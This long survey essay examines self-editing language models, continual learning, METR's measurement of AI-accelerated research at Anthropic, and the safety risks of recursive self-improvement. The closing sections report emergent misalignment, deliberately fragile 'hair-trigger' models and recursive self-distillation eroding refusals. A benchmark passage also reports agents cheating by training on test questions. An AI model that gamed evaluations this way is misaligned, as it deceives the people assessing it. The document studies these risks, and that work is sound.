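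The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, updating at most 500 slots at a time, and measured how much its score fell on a separate set of general questions. The score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the memory layer, which learned the new facts at least as well. In another test, the model learned from 1,824 pieces of Wikipedia articles, one after another, and again forgot much less with the memory layer.

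These are by far the longest sequences in this group of experiments. If the losses were steady, each new fact erased about 0.22% of the model's remaining older knowledge with full fine-tuning, 0.12% with LoRA, and 0.012% with the memory layer. Even at the memory layer's rate, 10,000 facts would erase about 69% of the older knowledge. A longer experiment could test whether the true rate slows down as the most fragile knowledge disappears, or speeds up as new facts compete for the same slots.

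Lin and colleagues' model had its memory layer from the start of pretraining, which limits the method's use. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) instead adds memory layers to existing models. It reports that a model trained this way learned quickly and forgot very little, while full fine-tuning severely damaged the model's reasoning.

An ordinary model can also protect its weights one by one. *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (Cho, Chunara and Cha, 2026) starts with a few questions that the model already answers correctly. From these, the model writes hundreds of similar questions, called self-probes, and answers them. A program then calculates the gradient of the loss on the old questions and the self-probes. For each weight, it multiplies this gradient by the change that training on the new material would make. If the result is positive, the change would probably increase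 the old loss, so the program makes the change smaller.

This is the same product as in the formula for Δ*L*_old, but the program applies it to each weight separately instead of summing over them. Because the model never trains on the self-probes, one with a wrong answer can slow down a useful change but can't teach the model that answer. This is an advantage over self-written replay for a system that sometimes hallucinates.

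Cho and colleagues tested five models with 0.6 to about 4 billion parameters. Their method kept more of the old correct answers than the main alternatives in 118 of 120 comparisons. They also had a model learn four sets of exam-style questions in sequence, with only eight saved examples from each earlier set. With their method, the model's final average accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 69.7% for replaying the saved examples. The method prevented 47% of the forgetting caused by ordinary fine-tuning in the smallest Qwen model and 69% in the largest, so it may work even better in larger models.

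### How far the tests have gone

| Method | Largest language model tested | Longest sequence tested |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL without protection | 7 billion parameters | 8 passages |
| Replay of old text | 1.7 billion | One set of puzzles |
| Self-written replay | 1 billion | Four tasks, on a model with 2 million |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 billion | One task |
| Self-distillation | 14 billion | Three skills, on a model with 7 billion |
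| Self-distillation with a larger teacher | 3 billion | One dataset |
| Gated adapters | 7 billion | 8 passages |
| Sparse memory layers | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts or 1,824 pieces of text |
| Self-probe gradients | About 4 billion | Four sets of questions |

A "task" here may involve thousands of training steps, so the lengths aren't directly comparable. Still, researchers tested the larger models only on short sequences, and the one method tested on long sequences used a small model. Continual learning may well be easier for larger models, since they have more spare capacity and learn better from their prompts. Nothing in the table suggests that forgetting is unsolvable, but it also doesn't show that any method would keep working through years of daily updates.

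A system could combine some of the methods. For example, it could write notes as SEAL does, learn from them by self-distillation, store the changes in a sparse memory and use a gate to catch failures. Each part addresses a different cause of forgetting, but their overhead would add up.

### Does the learning have to happen in the weights?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is only an approximation that it has to keep updating. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

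Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The published evidence for that algorithm mainly concerns a different problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues presented the algorithm as a remedy for this problem in *Nature* in 2024. It keeps resetting a small number of little-used units so that the network has fresh ones to learn with. A model that edits itself for years would need to avoid both problems, and fixing loss of plasticity may not fix forgetting.

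The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged between major releases and put new information in long prompts, written notes and searchable stores. *Memento-Skills* does this by giving an agent with frozen weights an external memory of skills that it can revise. Pari gave businesses similar advice about changing facts. Every so often, developers can retrain the model on the old and new material together, so the notes only have to last until the next release. This retraining is effectively replay on the largest scale, and it avoids most forgetting for the same reason that pretraining does.

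For facts, the evidence favours notes over weight updates. Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model the contents of Wikipedia articles, roughly 200,000 tokens in total, on natural disasters in 2025, after its training data ended. The model scored 89% on a strict test after self-distillation, 80% after fine-tuning on questions and answers, and 9% after training on the articles themselves. But the original model scored 91% with the right article in its prompt.

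That comparison favored retrieval, because the researchers always supplied the right article, whereas a real search program sometimes fetches the wrong one. Search would have particular trouble with a question like "Which countries required international humanitarian aid in 2025?", which depends on many articles. The self-distilled model answered 98% of such indirect questions correctly without search. However, some newer models could fit all 200,000 tokens of articles in the prompt and read them together.

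Skills give a better reason to change the weights. A programmer who has used a framework for a year doesn't look up every function, and notes covering everything they had learned would be extremely long. Yet in the 2026 experiment by Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, updating the weights added little to what the model gained from records in its prompt, though the model had only a few dozen tasks to learn from in each environment. The case for learning in the weights is strongest when a model has long experience to learn from, but experiments haven't tested this.

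The two approaches can also be combined. An agent could keep today's articles in a store and move only the lessons that keep proving useful into its weights. It would then need far fewer edits, and a loss of 0.01% per edit might be acceptable.

### What would count as success?

A convincing test would start with a capable model and give it, say, 5,000 documents in sequence, with one self-edit for each. The model would have to do several things at once:

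- **Remember the early edits.** To keep 90% of what the first document taught it, the model could lose no more than about 0.002% per edit on average. That is less than a fifth of the estimated rate for the memory layer.
- **Keep its old skills.** These should include abilities that the researchers didn't use in replay or in a gate, since a system can easily protect the tests it knows about.
- **Replace what is out of date.** Some documents should contradict earlier ones, and the model should give the new answer.
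- **Keep learning at the same speed.** Document 5,000 should take no more training than document 5.
- **Build on earlier edits.** Some questions should need facts from two documents that are thousands of edits apart, and some later documents should be easier to learn for a model that has absorbed the earlier ones.

Retesting every earlier document after each edit would take about 12.5 million tests in total. Testing a random sample of 100 after each edit would take about half a million, but might miss some of what the model lost.

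For recursive self-improvement, the most important skill to protect is the ability to write self-edits. SEAL's outer loop stores this ability in the same weights that the inner loop changes. If edits about ferries and court rulings slowly erode it, the model's notes for training itself get worse, and each later edit teaches it less. Researchers could check for this by asking the model to write notes on the same set of unfamiliar passages after every 500 edits, then using those notes to train fresh copies of the original model. Falling scores among the copies would mean the notes were getting worse, while rising scores would mean the model was learning from what it had read how to teach itself better.

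The researchers should run the same test on a frozen model that keeps all 5,000 documents in a searchable store. This model would have an advantage on isolated facts because it can't forget them. A fairer comparison would use questions that combine distant documents, and later documents that are easier to understand after reading the earlier ones. If the frozen model did just as well on these with less computation, there would be little reason to put the documents into the weights.

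## Could recursive self-improvement arrive without self-editing models?

A model doesn't have to change its own weights to take part in recursive self-improvement. It can work as a researcher and engineer at the company that trained it, and the company can use the results to train a better model, which then takes over the work. This is closer to I. J. Good's original idea than self-editing is. One round goes roughly like this:

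1. A company trains a model and freezes its weights.
2. Many copies of the model write code, run experiments, prepare training data and build tests. People direct the copies and check their results.
3. The company puts whatever worked into the training recipe for the next model.
4. The next model trains on the new recipe, and its copies begin another round.

The first model's discoveries reach the second model as code, data and settings. The first model can change any part of the training recipe, including the reward, the optimiser and the tests, all of which stay fixed in SEAL.

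This route makes the three problems described in the preceding sections less serious. Forgetting matters least, because periodic retraining avoids most of it. The drawback is that lessons from new experiments may take months to be trained into the weights.

Hallucination also does less harm. If a model wrongly predicts that some change will make training 10% cheaper, the company tests the change, finds no saving, and drops it. The experiment is wasted, but the false prediction never becomes training data. However, this only works where a test exists and produces a result reasonably soon.

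Generalisation is harder to do without, because research deals with unsolved problems. But a company can train a model on an enormous number of research problems and put the relevant papers in its prompt. The model then doesn't need to learn a method from one reading and a few pages of its own notes, which is what today's models do worst.

So the three breakthroughs don't logically have to come first. Whether the other route works is an empirical question, and most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic.

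### How much of the work does Claude do?

"Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September..." (Infobae, October 2026) reports, based on a securities filing, that Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

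A 45-fold increase in code can come with a much smaller increase in research. Suppose writing code takes half of a researcher's time. If AI makes that half 45 times faster and changes nothing else, a project still takes 51% as long as before, so the researcher is slightly less than twice as fast. The extra code may also be longer than necessary, or serve experiments that weren't worth the effort when code took longer to write.

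The 26% figure is more relevant, but it is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also implies that people lead about three-quarters of the work.

Staff opinions are not a reliable measure of research automation. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its February models posed very little risk from automated research. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and because METR's earlier research had found that answers to such questions tend to be badly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The same doubts apply to staff estimates that point the other way, such as the informal reports of a 12-fold speed-up that *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cites.

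### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure the effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to work at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

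The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
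| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

METR says the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that newer internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

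METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in pace (from 1 to 1.9), so without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably helped start it in late 2025.

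Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Halfway through, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

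These are good reasons to be cautious about the number, but weaker reasons to doubt that research has sped up at all, because METR saw the hidden evidence and had no obvious motive to exaggerate. The bigger limitation is that AECI measures well-specified tasks. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers at the company described "signs of life".

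### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, the company meets it when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and automation plausibly explains the increase. Expecting that pace is enough, even if the company hasn't yet observed it.

In August, Anthropic publicly described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, contrasts this with a private version of the same document. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was probably too high, though it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's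 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

By early November, Anthropic had warned in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the amended version of 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. This forecast deserves some weight because it comes from people who can see the unreleased models, but unlike METR's result, it isn't a measurement.

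### How much research labour does a doubling take?

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that if AI doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have more than doubled the amount of research labour. Her reasoning is that models improve through larger training runs and through better algorithms, which get more out of each unit of computing. If training runs grow at the old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace.

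Better algorithms in turn take both labour, *L*, and computing for experiments, *C*. In a simple model where both matter equally,

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ *L*⁰·⁵ × *C*⁰·⁵

If *C* stays on its old path, *L* has to rise by the square of the speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates a factor of about 10, with a lot of uncertainty. The staff's own estimates agree with this, but METR has doubts about such surveys, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

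Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attacks the assumption about *C*. If AI made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to buy them more computing for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which isn't the same thing. Tadepalli uses a similar model by Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ *L*⁰·⁵⁵ × *C*⁰·⁴⁵

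Doubling the rate takes 3.5 times as much labour if *C* stays fixed, but only twice as much if *C* doubles too. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below one half.

If the algorithms really are improving two to three times as fast, the two arguments explain it differently. AI may have multiplied research labour by about ten, or by only two or three while the experiment budget grew to match. Tadepalli's argument doesn't settle the matter either, because an incentive to buy computing isn't proof that Anthropic bought that much. But it is a serious problem for treating the doubling as evidence of recursion, since recursion requires bigger gains from the same resources, and chips are a resource that the model didn't make.

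### Faster research and gains that feed on themselves

Even if AI caused all of the speed-up, progress could stay at twice the old pace without accelerating further. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that readers tended to conflate: that AI will soon automate AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating even with a fixed amount of computing. Davidson moved strongly towards the first but only moderately towards the second.

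The second conclusion depends on three links: a more capable model supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. Davidson thinks METR's findings show that the first link is much stronger than expected. The findings are less informative about the second. Labour has roughly doubled the pace without a shortage of computing for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views, but a shortage could still come later. The last link looks slightly stronger than before, because some recent progress seems to have come from research getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning.

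A small calculation shows why the strength of each link matters. Suppose each generation doubles AI efficiency, which doubles the available research labour while experiment compute stays fixed. With Greenblatt's exponents, total effort rises by a factor of 2⁰·⁵⁵, or about 1.46. If each doubling also takes *D* times as much effort as the last, because the easier ideas are gone, the time per doubling changes by a factor of *D*/1.46.

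If *D* is 1.3 and one doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 10.7 months and the one after that 9.5. If *D* is 1.6, the three doublings take 12, 13.1 and 14.3 months. AI does all the research in both cases, but only the first, where the doublings get faster, is an intelligence explosion. Nobody has published a reliable value of *D* for a frontier laboratory.

METR's comparison of one period with another can't show whether the speed-up is still rising, because it gives a single estimate, from a period when the company's resources were also growing. A series of such estimates, adjusted for computing and staff, could show this. METR looked for bottlenecks and strong diminishing returns and, Mowshowitz reports, observed none, but Anthropic redacted that analysis. Cotra's headline forecast of superintelligence within a year is explicitly conditional on the acceleration compounding. Davidson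 thinks the acceleration may or may not compound, and adds that full automation would make progress two to three times faster even without a runaway loop.

### Long tasks and poor judgement

METR's other November publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), measures the time horizons of public models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. It is now up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

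The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. With an error that large, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

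Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This flat stretch of the curve can make early progress look better than it was, but it ends below one hour, so it can't explain the growth since March 2025.

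Models have done less well on tasks that call for judgement than on tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two judgement tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, similarly found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easy to apply.

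The failure to design a useful evaluation is the more worrying one for this route. Outside tests let a frozen model make mistakes without passing them on, and at present people have to keep inventing harder tests as models improve.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google released about their staff's use of AI to compare the length of task that models complete 80% of the time with extrapolations from METR's chart. The extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. At OpenAI, this length had also grown much more slowly since June than the extrapolations predicted.

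Naam's comparison uses extrapolated horizons rather than ones METR measured, and people inside a company may give AI a different mix of tasks. But these differences are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. The gap suggests that an agent with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily do three days of a researcher's ordinary work. This is consistent with METR's findings at Anthropic, because AI could double the pace of research by doing thousands of short tasks that people choose.

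### Agents that rewrite their own surroundings

Researchers can study recursion more directly in systems small enough to rerun. Most of these systems change the model's harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory, and leave its weights fixed.

The Darwin Gödel Machine works this way, and picks each agent to modify from an archive of earlier versions. Editing one's own code is itself a coding task, so a better coder might also be a better self-editor. To test this, the researchers had the original agent make all the modifications. The coding agents still improved, but less than when each one modified itself, which is some evidence that getting better at coding also made them better at improving themselves.

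Hyperagents, its successor, also lets the system rewrite the procedure for proposing changes. The paper reports that improvements to this procedure, such as a memory of earlier attempts, carried over to other kinds of task and accumulated across runs. This is better evidence than anything in SEAL that a system can get better at improving itself. But the underlying language model stays the same, and a better harness can presumably improve its results only so far.

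The more recent *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has a simpler target. It keeps the model and the harness fixed and changes only a written store of instructions, skills and memories. Zhu, Lin and colleagues tested it on the records of a fictional law firm, which contain 9,288 files and about 108 million tokens.

The system first reads the files and builds a guide to them. Then "solvers" attempt training tasks, while "learners" running on the same model study the failures and edit the instructions and skills. The system repeats the affected tasks and some it had already passed, and keeps an edit only if it fixes failures without causing new ones. Several learners can work on different subjects at once. Another learner then merges their edits and records what went wrong for next time.

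In one task, the system had to find the firm's latest signed deal with a "no-shop" clause, which stops a seller from seeking other buyers. Before training, the model accepted only clauses with that exact heading. Afterwards, it also looked for clauses headed "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation", read what each clause prohibited, and found a later deal.

The table shows the percentage of 100 new tasks on which the system satisfied every grading criterion.

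| Version | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 30 | 35 |
| After reading the files | 33 | 34 |
| After training, one learner | 43 | 37 |
| After training, several learners | 55 | 46 |

The all-or-nothing scoring makes the gains look bigger than they are. The average share of criteria satisfied rose only from 80.0% to 84.1% with DeepSeek and from 83.2% to 84.4% with Qwen, so the system mostly learned to finish answers it could already get nearly right. The scoring is still reasonable, since a legal answer with one serious omission may be useless. With only 100 tasks, Qwen's 11-point gain could also be partly luck.

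There's little sign of compounding. With several learners, training ran for five rounds, but the results in the table come from the second round for DeepSeek and the first for Qwen, which suggests that the later rounds didn't help. The weaker one-learner results come from the fourth round for DeepSeek and the fifth for Qwen. The learners' memory is supposed to make them better at learning, but Zhu and colleagues measure how well the system solves tasks, not whether a learner with that memory outperforms one without it.

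*Recursa* also gets more outside help than its name implies. People wrote the tasks and grading criteria, and a different model, Qwen3.8-Max, did the grading, though no stronger model wrote the edits. The researchers corrected 46 criteria that conflicted with the task or the source documents. A system trained on the faulty criteria could have learned to give wrong answers.

### Agents that train other models

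An agent that fine-tunes another model comes much closer to SEAL. It can write the training data, choose the settings, start the run and look at the results, with far more freedom than SEAL's short list of options allows.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents can improve other models. An agent was given a small pretrained model, a benchmark, and ten hours on one H100 processor, and asked to raise the model's score as much as possible. The best agent brought the small models to an average of about 23%, compared with 51% for the versions fine-tuned by their developers. The developers had far more time and computing power, but their models also had to be good at other tasks. On one narrow skill, calling software functions correctly, an agent raised a small Google model's score to 89%, while Google's own fine-tuned version scored 67%.

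Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a downloaded model that somebody else had already fine-tuned. This is the evaluator problem again, but the stakes are higher because an agent that can run any code has many more ways to raise a score than a model that only writes study notes.

The test dates from early 2026, and agents have improved a great deal since, so the low average is a poor guide to current ability. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would have grown more than fourfold between March and November. A more lasting limitation is that the agent trained a smaller model, which did not make the agent itself any better. For self-improvement to be recursive, an agent would have to help train its own successor, and the successor would have to be better at training models. Anything like that happens only at the AI companies, where METR found that people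 still make the most important contributions to training.

### Is any of this recursive?

The published research largely supports sceptics. The survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues found no reliable acceleration, and nearly all of the work in Chen and colleagues' review concerns improvement that levels off. *Recursa*'s runs with several learners fit that pattern.

One reply is that these surveys cover only experiments that universities and companies chose to publish, most of them short and cheap, so they couldn't have included what METR saw inside Anthropic. But the public can't see most of that evidence, so an outsider has to choose between published experiments that show no acceleration and a trustworthy summary of unpublished ones that shows some.

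Salvaggio's question about what the "self" is also becomes harder to answer here. At Anthropic, the "self" that improves is the company, with thousands of people, a growing supply of chips and a great deal of investors' money. Companies have long used their products to make better products, and using computers to design computer chips didn't lead to an intelligence explosion.

The comparison with chips is fair but incomplete, because a chip designer's computer never took over a quarter of the designer's job in six months. If Anthropic's estimate is even roughly right, the model's share of the improvement work is rising quickly, and the model, unlike the staff, gets better with each generation. Improvements can still compound when the "self" includes people, but anyone who claims recursion has to subtract what the people and the money contributed, and no public estimate does this convincingly.

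There is fairly strong evidence that models with frozen weights are speeding up AI research at one leading company, probably by a lot. The evidence for recursion is weak, since it is still unknown whether each gain makes the next one bigger.

### What could self-editing add?

Self-editing could shorten the delay between a discovery and a model that uses it. If a company retrains every six months, a lesson learned on a random day waits three months on average for the next training run. Weekly self-edits would cut that to days. How much this helps depends on how well models can rely on written notes until they are retrained, and so far notes have done most of what weight updates can do.

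SEAL trains a model to write useful training data, and that skill may be more valuable than the weight updates. A laboratory full of research agents produces huge logs of experiments, mostly failures, and somebody has to turn them into training data for the next model. Zhu and colleagues already propose using *Recursa*'s store of skills and memories as training data. An outer loop like SEAL's could learn which notes on the logs are worth training on by testing them on small models and keeping those that helped. The laboratory would then add the best notes to the data for its next full training run. No deployed model would have to edit itself, so damage could not build up over a long chain of edits.

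Self-editing might also improve judgement, where frozen models are weakest. People learn which research ideas are promising partly by seeing how their own choices turn out, and a model that retained the outcome of every project it had proposed might learn the same way. Models could also learn this from ordinary retraining on those outcomes, but they would learn it later.

A laboratory could test whether the difference matters by giving two groups of agents the same model, compute and research problems for three months. One group would keep written notes, while the other would also train on its notes every week. If the second group found ways to save more training compute, after subtracting the compute used for its own updates, and its lead grew from month to month, self-editing would be contributing something to this route that notes could not.

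## What dangers would a model that keeps changing its own weights bring?

A self-editing model could become dangerous without becoming more capable. For example, a thousand edits about unrelated subjects, such as ferries and court rulings, could weaken its tendency to refuse to help a poisoner. Other dangers would arise only with recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which improvements compound, mainly because people would have less time to notice mistakes. Experiments have already provided a fair amount of evidence about the effects of ordinary updates, but concerns about compounding improvements rest mostly on argument.

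### Why safety tests go out of date

Before releasing a model, developers ask it thousands of harmful or tricky questions and check its answers. They then freeze the weights, so every user gets the model that passed. A model that edits its own weights keeps changing after these tests, so the results still apply only if the edits changed nothing important.

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data are harmless. Pu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B complied with more harmful requests after a single pass of fine-tuning on benign data. Safety also changes between ordinary releases. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases from four model families and found that attempts to elicit harmful answers succeeded more often in newer GPT and Claude models (up 8% and 10%) and less often in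 newer Pixtral and Qwen models (down 7% and 5%). A new release changes a model far more than one self-edit does, but a year of self-edits might add up to as large a change.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no amount of testing a model's answers can guarantee how it will behave after an update, because two networks can give identical answers but learn differently. For example, suppose two networks each have two weights and output *w*₂*w*₁*x*. In the first, both weights are 1. In the second, *w*₁ is 100 and *w*₂ is 0.01. Both networks output *x*. One small step of gradient descent changes the product *w*₂*w*₁ by an amount proportional to *w*₁² + *w*₂², which is 2 for the first network and about 10,000 for the second. The same training example therefore changes the second network's output about 5,000 times as much.

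The researchers also built language models like this on purpose. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to answer safely at first but unsafely after one more step of training on 32 ordinary instructions. After that step, its share of safe answers on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 95% to 9%, while the unmodified Llama stayed at about 97%. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces such fragile models. The unmodified model's stability is reassuring about a single edit, but it is little evidence about what would happen after a thousand.

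### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, for example by asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

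Training on secure code didn't make the model broadly misaligned, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for flaws, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content.

A self-editing model is unlikely to write thousands of sabotaged programs to train on, but it might train on bad medical advice, or learn from its own logs that a shortcut passed the tests. Follow-up studies found emergent misalignment after training on either kind of material.

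Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of the gain on the task. Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping is enough, because coding skill and misalignment kept growing together in their 32-billion-parameter model. Both groups found that stronger or larger models tended to be affected more.

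Some remedies may also hide part of the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which three remedies reduced misaligned behaviour overall but left some that appeared only after certain prompts, including harmless ones. A quick test after each edit could easily miss this remaining misbehaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) explains that the cause of misalignment is still contested, so nobody can reliably predict which self-edits would be risky.

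### When the model writes the training text

The experiments above used training text from other sources, so they only suggest what self-editing might do. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. They applied self-distillation repeatedly, using each updated model as the next teacher. The only extra text in the teacher's prompt was the word "Excellent", and the training prompts were 20 harmful requests that the model initially refused or answered safely.

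Over many rounds, compliance with other harmful requests rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3, both with 14 billion parameters. "I like Owls" also did severe damage, while "Do not help with my request" did not. Even a simulated user who praised the refusals made Qwen3 less safe. Random harmless prompts did not reduce safety, but harmless prompts that the researchers selected for their likely effect did. Safety fell more in larger models, while scores on mathematics and instruction-following stayed intact.

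Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the extra text slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that each round builds on the last. This could escape notice. Suppose, for example, that each round multiplies the odds of complying by 1.2. A rate of 26% rises to 30% after one round, a difference that could be due to chance on a test of a few hundred questions. After 20 rounds the rate is 93%, although no single round adds as much as five percentage points. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one might approve all 20.

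Shao, Ren and colleagues (*Your Agent May Misevolve*, 2025) found a similar gradual decline in models trained by self-play with Absolute Zero. All the self-trained models they tested became less safe, even though their training data contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

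A model can become less safe even when its weights are frozen. When Shao and colleagues gave a frozen 480-billion-parameter coding model a memory of strategies from its past work, the share of harmful coding requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. *SEABench* (2026) is a benchmark for tracing such failures to the changes that agents make to their own memory and skills. But people can read a written memory and delete a bad entry, which is much harder to do with weights.

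Model-written text can also carry traits that nobody can see in it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained an ordinary GPT-4.1 on the rest. About 10% of the trained model's answers to neutral questions were misaligned. Training on the misaligned model's correct solutions to school maths problems had nearly the same effect (8%).

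Traits pass from one model to another this way only if the two started from the same or closely matched weights, as versions of a self-editing model do. A model that trains on its own notes already has whatever traits they carry, so the main risk is in passing notes between versions. If developers found a fault in June, restored the weights from March, and retrained them on the notes written since then, the fault could return even if every note were true. A successor trained from a different starting point would probably not inherit the fault this way.

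Self-generated training can also make a model safer. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) had a model write ethical dilemmas based on a specification of how it should behave, then train on its own graded answers. The model's score on one test of harmful behaviour fell from 22.6 to 14.8, and on another from 79.1 to 3.8. Unlike SEAL, which rewards only correct quiz answers, SIGMA rewards safe behaviour. SEAL's reading experiments couldn't have revealed a loss of refusals anyway, because their model had only been pretrained and had no safety training to lose.

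### What recursion would add

The usual argument for the danger of fast recursive self-improvement is that capability gains would come faster and faster, people would have less time to test each version, and small errors in a system's goals would pass to more powerful successors. Each of these claims depends on conditions that may not hold.

Intervals shrink only if AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder. Nobody has shown that it does. The rate of shrinkage also matters. If the first interval is 12 months and each later one is 11% shorter, they take about seven years to fall below three months. If each is half as long as the last, they take less than two years.

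Developers would run out of time for testing only if testing sped up less than research and they didn't wait for the results. AI can run many tests at once, but it can't shorten a three-month study of how a model behaves with real users. METR's assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks. A company could pause until such work was finished, but it would be under pressure not to if a competitor carried on. A model that edited itself daily would also keep changing during an eleven-week assessment, but unless its gains compounded, it would be about as capable at the end as when the assessors examined it.

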